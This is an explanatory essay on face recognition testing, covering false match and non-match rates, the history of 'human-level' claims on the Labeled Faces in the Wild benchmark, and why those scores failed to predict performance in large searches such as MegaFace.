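# Why claims of human-level performance fail in deployment: the record of face recognition and its lessons for frontier AI

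## How face recognition is scored

Face recognition software judges whether images of faces show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to identify people in photographs. The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) traces the work back to the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues built a system that needed people to mark the features of each face by hand. Takeo Kanade's 1973 doctoral thesis described what was probably the first fully automatic system. The approach now in use took hold in 2014, after researchers at Facebook trained a deep neural network (a many-layered program that learns from examples) on photographs of about 4,000 people.

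In 2014 and 2015, several teams reported that face recognition software had matched or outperformed people on a standard test. The same kind of software later made far more errors in stricter tests and in police use. Both findings come from real measurements, and reconciling them requires some knowledge of how testers count errors.

### From a photograph to a score

A face recognition system has three parts. A detector finds the face in an image, straightens it and resizes it. A feature extractor, today a neural network, turns the pixels into a list of numbers, which engineers call a template. A comparator then takes two templates and returns a single number, the similarity score. Wang and Deng (2018), in *Deep Face Recognition*, write the whole chain as one formula:

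M[F(P(image 1)), F(P(image 2))]

Here P prepares each image, F extracts the template and M measures how alike the two templates are.

The last step is usually simple. A template of several hundred numbers marks a point in a space with as many dimensions, and the comparator measures the straight-line distance or the angle between two such points. Nearly all the difficulty lies in F. Developers train this network on large collections of labelled photographs until it places pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart, whatever the lighting, pose or expression. Most of the people whose faces the system will later process are not in those collections, so the network has to apply what it learned to new faces.

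Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores, and no standard governs the choice. The National Academies list some scales that run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or 0 to 19,000, and one from 2 to 3. The score is not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that two photographs show the same person. A low score is also ambiguous, because a blurred photograph of the right person can score as low as a sharp photograph of a stranger.

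The system's owner sets a threshold, and the system declares a match when a score is at or above it. The supplier often recommends a value, but the owner can choose another, so the same program can treat people very differently depending on the threshold.

### Checking a face and searching for one

Verification, or one-to-one matching, is the task of deciding whether two images show the same person. A phone does this when it compares the face in front of it with the owner's. Identification, or one-to-many matching, is the task of searching a database of known faces, the gallery, for the person shown in one image, the probe.

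*Labeled Faces in the Wild*, by Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, further divides identification into closed-set and open-set. In closed-set identification, the tester guarantees that the person in the probe is in the gallery, so the system only has to rank the right entry first. In open-set identification, the person may not be in the gallery, and the system must then report that the person is absent. Most uses outside the laboratory are open-set. When a casino checks its visitors against a list of known cheats, for example, almost none of them are on it. According to the National Academies, current algorithms cannot yet report that a person is missing from the gallery without losing some of their ability to find people who are in it.

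### Two errors and one accuracy figure

A verification system can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate. Write t for the threshold.

- False match rate: FMR(t) = the probability that the score is at least t when the images show different people.
- False non-match rate: FNMR(t) = the probability that the score is below t when the images show the same person.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition software, estimates both error rates by counting. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) compute the share of pairs in a large different-person set that score at or above the threshold t, and the share of pairs in a same-person set that score below it.

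Many academic tests report accuracy instead, meaning the share of all pairs that the system gets right. Suppose a test has n same-person pairs and n different-person pairs. The system gets n × (1 − FNMR) of the first kind right and n × (1 − FMR) of the second. Dividing the sum by 2n gives

accuracy = 1 − (FMR + FNMR) / 2

Accuracy on a balanced test is one minus the average of the two error rates, so it doesn't show how large each rate is.

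A toy case shows how much it can conceal. Take ten same-person pairs with scores of 0.48, 0.57, 0.63, 0.70, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.95, and ten different-person pairs with scores of 0.05, 0.11, 0.16, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.38, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.66. Moving the threshold upwards gives these results:

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 30% | 0% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 10% | 85% |
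| 0.60 | 10% | 20% | 85% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 30% | 85% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 60% | 70% |

Raising the threshold never increases the false match rate and never reduces the false non-match rate. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.70 leaves accuracy at 85 percent because the changes in the two rates cancel exactly, but the system goes from accepting three strangers in ten to accepting none.

Rival products with the same accuracy can also make very different errors. Suppose two systems each score 97 percent on a balanced test of 6,000 pairs. System A has an FMR of 0.1 percent and an FNMR of 5.9 percent, and system B has the reverse, so each makes 180 mistakes. At the door of a secure building, A would let in 1 of 1,000 strangers who each claim to be a member of staff, while B would let in 59. Of 1,000 genuine members of staff, A would turn away 59 and B would turn away 1. A laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens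 would want A. Somebody sorting family photographs might well prefer B, because a wrongly grouped picture does little harm. The accuracy figure doesn't help either buyer choose, and it is even less useful where one kind of pair is far more common than the other.

A system's operating point is the threshold at which it runs, which sets the balance between the two errors. NIST usually fixes the FMR, finds the threshold that produces it, and reports the FNMR at that threshold. Systems tested at the same FMR can then be compared directly by their FNMR. Testers can also plot FNMR against FMR for every possible threshold, which shows all the operating points on one curve.

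Small tests cannot establish that a false match rate (FMR) is very low. If N independent comparisons of different people produce no false matches, the true FMR could still be as high as about 3/N, by the statistical rule of three. A balanced test of 6,000 pairs contains 3,000 different-person pairs, so even a perfect result cannot rule out an FMR of about 1 in 1,000. For its visa photographs, NIST used on the order of 10 billion different-person comparisons, which lets it report results at an FMR of one in a million. The claims of 2014 and 2015 relied on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test using news photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) calls this an easy task because the test's metric is close to the point where the two error rates are equal, and so measures verification at very high FMRs.

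### Errors in a search

Searches have their own error rates because each search involves many comparisons, any of which can produce a false match. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold. It tends to rise as the gallery grows unless someone raises the threshold or the software adjusts its scores. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person, because that person's score falls below the threshold or too many other faces rank higher. NIST also counts a miss when the software crashes or cannot find a face in the probe.

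How an operator sets the threshold depends on the job. Grother and colleagues distinguish three uses in their 2021 report:

| Use | Example | Threshold | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming that someone is enrolled | Entry to a gym or cruise ship | High | Rare, mainly after a rejection |
| Checking that someone is not enrolled | Spotting a deportee or a duplicate licence application | High | Rare, after an alarm |
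| Investigation | A photograph from a crime scene | Zero | Always |

In the last row, the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, whether or not the person searched for is in the gallery, so its FPIR is always 100 percent. Every search for an absent person produces a list of innocent people, and the only protection against a false identification is the person who reviews the list. The National Academies note that this reviewer may be untrained or under time pressure.

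In the other two uses, the operating point can depend on how many cases the available reviewers can check. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and has enough staff to review 10 cases an hour. That is 240 cases in 24 hours, so the office might aim for an FPIR of 240 in 10,000, or 2.4 percent.

A strict threshold makes even the best software miss more people. In NIST's searches of a gallery of 12 million police mugshots, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first about 0.1 percent of the time when no threshold applied. When NIST set the threshold so that only one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery returned anyone, the two best algorithms missed between 3 and 5 percent of the people who were in it. All the others on the same chart missed more than 8 percent. Each of these figures is a fair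 description of the technology, so a seller could accurately quote the first and a critic the last.

### What "human level" compares

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a rule for scoring them. It is useful because everyone takes the same test. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on that test. A parity claim is a statement that a system does a task at least as well as people, usually made because its benchmark score has reached the human baseline.

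*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, says a sound baseline requires a large sample of people doing the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. Evaluations often fall short of this standard. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that a surprising number of evaluations claimed to measure human-like performance without collecting any human data. Readers also need details of the human test to know what a machine has equalled. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and where their test differed from the machine's.

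For faces, the phrase "human level" leaves at least four choices open.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that a human-level claim depends on the benchmark and on the sample of people tested, and that researchers tend to use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That sample is sensible for measuring general abilities, but it is a poor comparison for a job that a police force gives to trained face examiners. Familiarity with the faces also matters. People who took the Labeled Faces in the Wild test had already seen many of its celebrities, which Learned-Miller and colleagues call an unfair advantage.

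Accuracy also depends on the images. The mugshots in NIST's 12-million search were mostly of cooperative people facing a camera with an attendant present. The National Academies hold that any accuracy figure needs a description of how the photographs were taken, because accuracy drops sharply without those conditions.

People, like machines, trade false matches against misses. Someone who says "same person" only when quite certain will make few false matches but many misses, and someone who says it more readily can be just as accurate overall with more false matches and fewer misses. A machine can therefore be as accurate as people and still make several times as many false matches.

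Finally, the setting differs. In a benchmark, the system usually judges two prepared images, while a police search involves a gallery, a candidate list, a reviewer and a decision about what to do next. Burnell and colleagues say that benchmark testing is no substitute for testing a system in its intended workflow.

### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it processes in use. In face recognition, it changes the error rates even when the software and the threshold stay the same. Blur, shadow or ageing lowers the scores of same-person pairs, so more of them fall below the threshold and the false non-match rate (FNMR) rises. Pairs of different people who look alike score higher, so more of them clear the threshold and the false match rate (FMR) rises.

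Identical twins are an extreme example. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, took five algorithms that did well on mugshots and set each one's threshold to give an FMR of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary same-sex pairs. At those thresholds, the algorithms missed about 0.2 percent of true matches, but their FMR on identical twins was at least 99.5 percent. Raising the thresholds enough to separate the twins would have made the FNMR too high for the algorithms to be useful. A human reviewer with sharp photographs can sometimes tell adult twins apart by scars and moles, but most algorithms shrink each face to an image as small as 112 by 112 pixels, in which such marks are often invisible.

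Milder shifts are normal in face recognition. According to the National Academies, developers rarely train their models on images from the place where a customer will use them, and the installed software typically stays fixed until the next upgrade. NIST reproduces part of this situation by withholding its test images from developers. But its photographs come from particular cameras and procedures, which will differ from those in a shop or on a street.

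In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed more than 100 face datasets to understand why academic papers kept reporting near-perfect scores while pilots in public places failed. They define an evaluation as any process that determines whether a technology is suitable for its intended use in a specified context. By that definition, a benchmark score is at most one part of an evaluation, because it leaves out the intended use and the context.

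## The claim that machines matched people, 2007 to 2015

Until the mid-2000s, researchers tested face recognition programs against one another but rarely against people, although people did most of the face matching in security work. In 2007, *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans*, by O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, compared seven leading algorithms with a group of university students on the same face-matching task. Three algorithms beat the students on difficult pairs of photographs, and six beat them on easy pairs.

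The photographs came from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a competition funded by the US government. Each pair combined a picture taken in controlled light, like a passport photograph, with one taken in uncontrolled light, for example in a corridor. A change in lighting can alter an image of a face more than a change of person does. The competition involved about 128 million such pairs, too many for people to judge, so the researchers picked 240. They sorted the pairs using an older algorithm's similarity scores, and counted as difficult those pairs of the same person with unusually low scores and those of different people with unusually high ones. All the faces were white, and men were paired only with men and women only with women, so nobody could tell two people apart by race or sex alone.

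Forty-nine students saw each pair for two seconds and rated, on a five-point scale, how sure they were that it showed one person or two. Another group with unlimited time did no better, but cutting the time to half a second lowered accuracy. The researchers used the ratings to plot the students' trade-off between false matches and misses and compared that curve with each algorithm's, so the result doesn't depend on choosing one favorable threshold.

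The students did not know the people in the photographs. O'Toole and colleagues point out that using unfamiliar faces suits a comparison with a security guard but may not show human ability at its best, since people recognise familiar faces well despite changes in light and pose. An algorithm could also outperform the students without being very accurate. On the full set of pairs, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the median algorithm accepted only 42 percent of the true matches. When both photographs had controlled lighting, the median was 91 percent. A sample of 240 pairs is far too small to show how the students would have done at that false match rate.

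In *Humans versus Algorithms*, Phillips, O'Toole and Narvekar later drew on this competition and a 2006 test of commercial products, and again concluded that machines could compete with people at matching faces across changes in lighting.

### A test made from news photographs

The better-known claims of 2014 and 2015 rest on a different test, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Learned-Miller and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst released it in 2007, with 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Most earlier face databases came from laboratories, where researchers controlled the pose, light and expression. The Amherst team wanted pictures taken for purposes other than face recognition, so they began with news photographs that a group at Berkeley had gathered from the web.

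They ran the Viola-Jones detector, a standard program for finding faces, on these photographs and discarded its mistakes by hand. They then removed duplicates, used the captions to help name each person, and dropped anyone they couldn't name. Finally, they cropped and resized every picture to 250 by 250 pixels. Only 1,680 of the people appear in more than one photograph.

The benchmark consists of 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of the same person and half of different people, divided into ten groups. To make a same-person pair, the researchers drew a person at random from those with at least two photographs and drew two of that person's pictures. For a different-person pair, they drew two people at random and one picture of each. A developer trains a system on nine groups, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test. Nobody in the test group may appear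 in the training data. The published score is the mean of the ten accuracies, with its standard error, which indicates how far chance might have moved the mean.

Random drawing makes many of the different-person pairs easy. Taigman, Yang and colleagues put the share of males in LFW at about 75 percent in *DeepFace*, a 2014 paper from Facebook. At that share, 37.5 percent of randomly drawn pairs (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) would be a man and a woman. Many others would differ plainly in age, skin colour or hair. The 2007 lighting study had excluded such pairs. Other researchers later reasoned that a determined impostor would look for a victim who resembled him, so they built a variant of LFW that replaced the random different-person pairs with 3,000 pairs of similar-looking people picked out by online workers.

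The photographs also have few or no examples of many kinds of people and conditions. According to the Labeled Faces in the Wild home page, the set has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women. Many ethnic groups have very few members in the set, or none. Poor light, low resolution, extreme poses and heavily covered faces are also uncommon. This is partly because the database includes only faces found by a face detector that works best on people facing the camera. Most of the faces are within 20 degrees of frontal.

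Publishing the test pairs was another weakness. Learned-Miller and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that a secret test set is the best protection against developers who tune their programs to the answers. For practical reasons they released everything, and asked developers to experiment on a separate set of pairs and use the 6,000 test pairs as rarely as possible. More than 50 papers later reported improvements on the benchmark. Even if every team followed the rules, the best score from many attempts on the same pairs would be somewhat higher than the winning system's score on new pairs.

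### Where the human figure came from

LFW had no human baseline for its first two years. Kumar, Berg and colleagues supplied one in 2009 in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, as a side experiment in a paper about a new algorithm. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small sums. Ten workers judged whether each pair of photographs showed the same person and rated their confidence, and the researchers averaged the ten replies. Each run through the test required 60,000 judgments.

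They ran the test in three versions:

| What the workers saw | Accuracy | Wrong pairs in 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 99.20% | 48 |
| The face, with most of the rest blacked out | 97.53% | 148 |
| The rest of the photograph, with the face blacked out | 94.27% | 344 |

In the last row, people who could not see a face still judged 94 percent of the pairs correctly, while the best algorithm in the same paper got about 85 percent right from the faces. News photographs contain many clues to identity outside the face. Two pictures of a tennis player may both show a court, some pictures of the same person have the same background, and hair also helps. Kumar and colleagues concluded that face recognition programs should ignore everything outside the face, because such clues could raise a score on LFW without helping on real data. They blacked out the background for their own programs.

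The cropped-face figure of 97.53 percent was therefore the natural target for software that looks only at faces. It came from averaging ten workers' replies, which removes many individual mistakes, so it isn't the accuracy of a typical person. If each worker were right on 80 percent of pairs and made mistakes independently, a majority vote of ten, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right about 98 percent of the time. Real workers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pairs, so the true gain must have been smaller. Kumar and colleagues published only the pooled results, which don't show how well one worker would have done alone.

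The celebrities in LFW also raised the human score, because a worker who recognises the same actress in both pictures does not need to compare the faces. Cropping out the background does not remove this advantage. Programs cannot have it, because the rules forbid training them on photographs of anyone in the test.

Other features of the experiment put the workers at a disadvantage. They received no training examples, although the algorithms did, and they were not selected for their skill with faces. The figures measure the pooled judgments of untrained online workers, many of whom had probably seen some of the people shown before, not the accuracy of a professional or of an ordinary person looking at strangers. Researchers began comparing professionals with modern algorithms only in 2018.

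### DeepFace reaches the cropped-face figure

Facebook's DeepFace came within a fraction of a percentage point of the cropped-face baseline in 2014. Its advantage was the amount of training data. Taigman and colleagues trained it on 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 Facebook users, 800 to 1,200 of each, whereas one of the best earlier systems had learned from about 100,000 photographs of some 3,000 people.

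To prepare an image, DeepFace locates six points around the eyes, nose and mouth and uses them to straighten and scale the picture. It then finds 67 more points, fits them to an average three-dimensional model of a head, and warps the image into a frontal view. This preparation greatly improved accuracy on LFW, which was 87.9 percent without any alignment and 94.3 percent with only the two-dimensional step.

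The frontal image then passes through a neural network with nine layers and more than 120 million adjustable values. The network was trained to identify which of 4,030 people each picture showed. Its final layer could identify only those people, so the researchers removed it after training and used the output of the layer before it, a list of 4,096 numbers, as the template of a face.

A single network, with no training on LFW, scored 95.92 percent. Using LFW's training pairs to learn how to weigh the differences between two templates raised this to 97.00 percent. The final version combined several networks trained on differently prepared images and from different random starting points. It scored 97.35 percent, with a standard error of 0.25 points.

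Taigman and colleagues compared DeepFace's 97.35 percent with a score of 97.53 percent labelled "Human, cropped". The difference of 0.18 points, about 11 pairs in 6,000, is smaller than the standard error, so LFW could not separate DeepFace from the pooled workers. The paper was carefully worded, with a title about closing the gap to human-level performance and an abstract that described the system as closely approaching that level. But its table of results omits the workers' score on whole photographs. The workers made 48 mistakes with those, and DeepFace made 159, more than three times as many.

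Both comparisons are defensible. The cropped version gives people roughly the same information as the machine, so it better tests whether the software compares faces as well as people do. The whole-photograph version better reflects what people can do when none of the picture is hidden. Readers told only that a machine has reached human level cannot tell which comparison was made.

### The systems that passed it

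Within weeks, Lu and Tang (2014) claimed in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* that a machine had surpassed human-level performance on the benchmark for the first time, with a score of 98.52 percent. That was higher than people's score on cropped faces, but still below the 99.20 percent they achieved with whole photographs.

GaussianFace used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that lets a model's complexity grow with the data, rather than a deep network. It learned from several face collections at once. Lu and Tang chose this design because most existing methods assumed that training and test photographs came from the same source, and could lose much of their accuracy when they didn't. They described this distribution shift as a practical problem in the same paper that reported that GaussianFace had outperformed people.

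Deep networks soon took the lead again. The DeepID series, by Sun and colleagues, used many small networks, each processing a different patch of the face. The first version scored 97.45 percent, just under the cropped-face figure. DeepID2 trained its networks to name people and, as an added goal, to give similar outputs for two pictures of the same person, and the score rose to 99.15 percent. DeepID2+ used larger networks and more photographs and reached 99.47 percent, passing the whole-photograph figure as well. DeepID3 reached 99.53 percent in 2015.

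The Chinese company Megvii scored 99.50 percent on LFW with a fairly simple ten-layer network trained on 5 million photographs, but its developers found that high accuracy on LFW did not carry over to a real security check. Google's *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) then reported 99.63 percent after training on between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people.

FaceNet dispensed with the naming task and trained the network directly on distances. Its training examples were triplets: a picture a of some person, another picture p of the same person, and a picture n of somebody else. The network f turns each picture into a list of 128 numbers, and training pushes it to satisfy

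‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The two squared terms are squared distances between faces, and α is a margin, which the researchers set at 0.2. Two pictures of one person must be closer together than pictures of two different people by at least this margin. A triplet that breaks this rule adds a penalty equal to the shortfall, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty.

Most random triplets already satisfy the rule, so the network learns nothing from them. Using the most similar-looking strangers can make the network collapse early in training, so that it gives every face the same output. Schroff and colleagues instead chose strangers who were farther away than the matching picture but still inside the margin.

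The table below lists the main scores in order, including the three human results. The machine accuracies and most of the training figures come from a later survey of LFW by Learned-Miller and colleagues, and the error counts are calculated from the accuracies.

| Who or what took the test | Training data | Accuracy | Wrong pairs in 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People, face hidden** | – | 94.27% | 344 |
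| DeepFace | 4.4 million photographs | 97.35% | 159 |
| DeepID | 203,000 photographs | 97.45% | 153 |
| **People, cropped face** | – | 97.53% | 148 |
| GaussianFace | 200,000 pairs | 98.52% | 89 |
| DeepID2 | 203,000 photographs | 99.15% | 51 |
| **People, whole photograph** | – | 99.20% | 48 |
| DeepID2+ | 290,000 photographs | 99.47% | 32 |
| Megvii | 5 million photographs | 99.50% | 30 |
| DeepID3 | 290,000 photographs | 99.53% | 28 |
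| FaceNet | 100–200 million photographs | 99.63% | 22 |
| Tencent (commercial system) | 1 million photographs | 99.65% | 21 |

### What the scores established

The error rate of the best systems on LFW fell from about 10.5 percent in 2009 to about 0.35 percent in 2015, roughly a thirtyfold reduction. This was real progress, because the test used ordinary press photographs, with varied poses, expressions and backgrounds, of people the systems had never seen. A few years earlier, many researchers had assumed that machines could not match faces in such pictures.

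The claim that machines beat people on this test also holds up. From DeepID2+ onwards, the leading systems made fewer mistakes than the pooled workers did with whole photographs, even though the workers benefited from having their answers averaged, recognising celebrities and seeing the background. The systems would very likely have beaten a single worker looking at cropped pictures of strangers by a wider margin, although nobody ran that comparison on LFW.

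It is less clear how much of the achievement came from the algorithms and how much from the photographs used to train them. LFW's original rules were written for developers who trained only on LFW. Many teams used other data as well, so in 2014 Learned-Miller and colleagues split the results into six categories according to the data each team had used. Every machine in the table is in the most permissive category, which allows unlimited outside photographs labeled with names. In the strictest supervised category, which allows no outside data, Arashloo and colleagues reached 95.89 percent in 2014, below the cropped-face figure. The size of the training set was not the only factor, since DeepID2+ outscored DeepFace with about a fifteenth as many photographs. But companies kept the largest collections private, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments to find out what had made the difference.

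There were also early signs that the scores depended on the kind of picture. DeepFace and FaceNet were also tested on YouTube Faces, which uses pairs of video clips. Video frames are usually worse than press photographs because of motion blur and distance. A single DeepFace network scored 91.4 percent, or 92.5 percent after the test's owners corrected some labels. FaceNet scored 95.12 percent. Its error rate was about 13 times as high as on LFW, even though the people in the clips were a subset of the celebrities in LFW.

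### The top of the scale

By 2015, systems had almost no room left to improve on LFW. In their survey, Learned-Miller and colleagues examined all 22 of FaceNet's errors and found that five were labeling errors in LFW, which listed pictures of two different people as pictures of one person. One of the 17 genuine mistakes involved a picture of the actress Nicole Kidman wearing an artificial nose to play Virginia Woolf.

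With five wrong labels, a perfect system would score 5,995 out of 6,000, or about 99.9 percent. To score higher, it would have to repeat the test's mistakes, and Learned-Miller and colleagues say that a very accurate system that did this would probably have been fitted to the test in some way. By January 2018, the Labeled Faces in the Wild home page listed seven wrongly labelled same-person pairs, which lowers a perfect system's score slightly further. Two of these errors arose because the database lists two different men as Jim O'Brien. The curators have left the errors in place to keep new scores comparable with old ones.

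Near the maximum LFW score, the ranking of systems means little, and a buyer could not sensibly use it to choose between them. Only 11 pairs separate DeepID2+ from the Tencent system, and the standard errors of the top five scores range from 0.09 to 0.36 points, or roughly 5 to 22 pairs.

LFW's curators write on its home page that they published it to help researchers make progress on verification, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". Besides the missing groups and conditions, they explain that LFW is too small to support firm conclusions about any subgroup, so a high overall score cannot show that a program works well for, say, elderly women. They direct people who want to assess a product to resources such as NIST's tests.

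Learned-Miller and colleagues warn in their survey that accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to accuracy in a search. Their example is an office building with 901 people enrolled in its security system, which uses software that is 99 percent accurate on pairs and wrongly matches 1 percent of strangers. When an employee arrives, the system compares the face with all 901 entries. It will probably match the right one, but it will also match about nine of the other 900. The system must then choose among ten people who look alike. If it chooses correctly half the time, which they would consider impressive, software with 99 percent accuracy on pairs identifies only 50 percent of the staff. With 9,901 people enrolled, it would have to choose among about 100.

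The same arithmetic applies to FaceNet, although its error rate was lower than the 1 percent in this example. If its errors on LFW were split evenly between the two kinds of pair, about 0.37 percent of comparisons between strangers would produce a match. Searching a database of one million people would then return about 3,700 wrong names. To avoid this, an operator would need a far stricter threshold than the one behind the record score, and LFW has too few different-person pairs to determine where to set it.

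## Stricter error limits, larger databases and poorer images, from 2015

Megvii's developers had a system that scored 99.50 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and they also tested it on a task closer to what their customers wanted it to do. Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015), in *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, used identity photographs of Chinese people to imitate a security check. With the threshold set for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000, the system accepted only 66 percent of the true matches, which they said did not meet the application's requirements.

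They attributed much of the trouble to age. Their training pictures came from the web and mostly showed celebrities, who tend to be young, smiling and wearing makeup, and few of the pictures showed how one person's face changes over the years. Collecting more pictures of the same kind did not always help. Accuracy on LFW rose steadily when they added people at random from their collection. When they started with the people who had the most photographs, accuracy peaked at about 10,000 people, and adding others with only a few pictures each then lowered it.

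The developers also showed people the system's failures. People solved 90 percent of them, averaged over ten independent results, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the machine was still far from human level on this task. The test does not support that conclusion, because people judged only the cases that the machine had got wrong. If a person and a machine each failed on 10 percent of pairs at random, each would solve 90 percent of the other's failures, even though they were equally accurate.

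People probably found more of the true matches than the machine in this case. If all the machine's failures were missed matches, people would have had to miss nearly half of the pairs it got right to find only as many matches as it did. But nobody measured how often people would have judged two different people to be the same, so part of their success may have come from a tendency to answer "same person". The result does show that most of the photographs were good enough for a correct answer, so poor images alone cannot explain the machine's failures.

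### Why LFW could not reveal the problem

By the rule of three, LFW's 3,000 different-person pairs are far too few to test a limit of 1 in 100,000. The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system's true FMR is p. If the pairs are independent, the chance that it makes no false match in N of them is (1 − p)^N. A tester who sees no false matches can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of p that would give such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

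(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−Np). Taking logarithms gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

For LFW, this bound is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times Megvii's limit of 1 in 100,000. Showing that the FMR is within Megvii's limit takes about 300,000 independent comparisons with no false matches.

Megvii's system made 30 errors on LFW. If half of them were false matches, its FMR on that test was 15 in 3,000, or 500 times the limit in the identity check. The same software was running at very different operating points in the two cases.

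Measuring a low error rate takes more data than putting an upper bound on it. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) sets out two rules of thumb that testers use. The looser rule requires enough comparisons to expect ten false matches, which leaves an uncertainty of about 62 percent either way. The stricter rule requires enough to expect 30. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the looser rule requires one million independent comparisons and the stricter rule three million.

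Large tests can also contain fewer independent comparisons than they seem to. IJB-C, a benchmark with 3,531 people, has 15.6 million different-person comparisons, but they are not independent because each person appears in thousands of them. Someone who resembles many others can therefore produce many false matches. Dai and colleagues repeatedly resampled the people in the test to see how much the measured FMR varied. At an FMR of one in a million, the test was only as precise as one with about 2.7 million independent comparisons. That many comparisons should produce between two and three false matches, which is too few under either rule, yet researchers routinely publish IJB-C results at that FMR.

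### How errors grow with the gallery

If a search compares a probe with N strangers, the expected number of false matches is

N × FMR

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Learned-Miller and colleagues describe a 901-person office where the FMR is 1 percent. Each arrival produces nine false matches on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^900, or about 99.99 percent. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the office would need an FMR of about 1 in 90,000, which is close to the FMR at which Megvii's system accepted only two-thirds of true matches. Even one large office therefore needs a lower FMR than LFW can test.

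The table gives the expected number of false matches in one search, with the chance of at least one in brackets.

| FMR | 900 strangers | 10,000 strangers | 1 million strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 (99.99%) | 100 (over 99.99%) | 10,000 (over 99.99%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 (59%) | 10 (over 99.99%) | 1,000 (over 99.99%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009 (0.9%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 10 (over 99.99%) |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0009 (0.09%) | 0.01 (1%) | 1 (63%) |

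The expected numbers hold whether or not the comparisons are independent. The percentages are usually too high for real faces, because false matches cluster on people who resemble many others. This clustering means that fewer searches produce false matches, but the errors repeatedly affect the same people.

Gallery size matters even when the system uses no threshold and only ranks the candidates. Let q be the share of strangers who look more like the probe than the right person's gallery photograph does. The right person ranks first only if none of the N strangers in the gallery belongs to that share, which has a probability of (1 − q)^N. A photograph that scores higher than 99.99 percent of strangers ranks first 99.9 percent of the time against ten strangers, but almost never against a million, because about 100 of them will score higher.

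### A million distractors

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues tested this effect on leading systems in *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2016). They collected just over a million photographs of about 690,000 people from the photo-sharing site Flickr as distractors, the faces of people nobody was searching for. The lead researcher told IEEE Spectrum that so many programs scored above 95 percent on LFW that face recognition seemed solved (*One Million Faces Challenge Even the Best Facial Recognition Algorithms*).

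For each search, the researchers hid one photograph of a known person among the distractors and used another of the same person as the probe. The system succeeded if it ranked the hidden photograph first. The probes came from two collections. One had 50 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, half of them women. The other, FG-NET, had 975 photographs of 82 people at different ages, in some cases more than 40 years apart. The researchers varied the number of distractors from ten to a million and kept the probes the same.

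With ten distractors, which they considered equivalent to LFW, the top systems all found the celebrities more than 95 percent of the time. With a million, the results were as follows:

| System | Training photographs | Celebrities found | FG-NET people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTechLAB, large model | 18.4 million | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| Google FaceNet | More than 500 million | 70.5% | 74.6% |
| Faceall, normalised version | 839,000 | 64.8% | 25.0% |
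| Faceall | 839,000 | 64.0% | 26.2% |
| Barebones | 365,000 | 59.4% | 12.3% |
| NTechLAB, small model | 494,000 | 58.2% | 29.2% |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 33.7% | 15.8% |

FaceNet had made only 22 errors on LFW, but a newer version of it failed to find nearly three celebrities in ten. Systems also differed in ways on the large gallery that had not been visible on the small one. A buyer choosing by LFW scores could not have known that one product would find more than twice as many people as another in a large database, or that most products would do badly when the photographs were taken years apart. Children and teenagers were harder to find than adults, possibly because the training sets contained few of them.

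Verification rates hardly changed between 10,000 and a million distractors, because the false match rate (FMR) is a share of comparisons and doesn't depend on their number. Searching became harder as distractors were added, even though the system could compare two faces as well as before. MegaFace was still easier than many real searches in one respect, because it was closed-set, meaning that every person searched for was in the database.

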